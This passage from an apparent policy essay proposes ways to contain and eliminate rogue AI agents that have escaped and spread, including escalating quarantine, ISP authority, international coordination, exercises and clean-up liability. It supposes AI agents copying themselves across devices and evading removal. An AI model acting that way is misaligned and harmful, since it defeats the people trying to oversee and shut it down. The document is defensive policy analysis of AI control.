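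Broader measures need a named official to authorise them and a high threshold for use. In a 2025 paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer considers three ways to fight a rogue AI that has spread around the world: a global internet shutdown, a high-altitude nuclear explosion whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics, and specialised AI tools to hunt it. Each might fail and could do enormous damage. Freitas and Merkle's comparison with firefighting, which ranges from kitchen extinguishers to fleets of aircraft, is a more useful model for ordinary escapes. A plan could start with one machine, then extend to the owner's account, the provider's network and finally a whole class of devices, moving up only when the smaller step had failed.

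Gruetzemacher also distinguishes containing an AI from eliminating it, and wants containment to stay in place until elimination is complete. Otherwise the surviving copies would spread again under the same conditions as before. The Morris worm showed a drawback of containment, which is that cutting the connections that carry copies also cuts off repairs. A regulator could ask providers to let an infected device reach only the sites that supply its updates.

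Internet providers would need clear legal authority to quarantine customers. The clean-up of the Mirai malware gives some idea of how much quarantine would help. It removed about 16.5 per cent of the remaining infections a day, just enough to shrink the population in the illustration. Among customers who received no notice, the rate was about 9 per cent a day, too slow to shrink it.

Governments should also agree in advance whom to call and what evidence justifies a request to suspend a server abroad. They could practise responding, too. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

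The plan also needs a way to pay for the clean-up. The $500,000 fine was unrelated to the cost of clearing irrigation canals for years, and landowners were left with the grass when federal regulation ended. A rule could make whoever released or lost the agent pay for the clean-up, without a fixed cap, and require large developers to carry insurance for it. The person who released an agent built on open weights may be anonymous or unable to pay, so the plan would also need a public or industry fund. The duty to search should continue for a set period after the last detection, perhaps a year, and resume if a stored copy starts running again.
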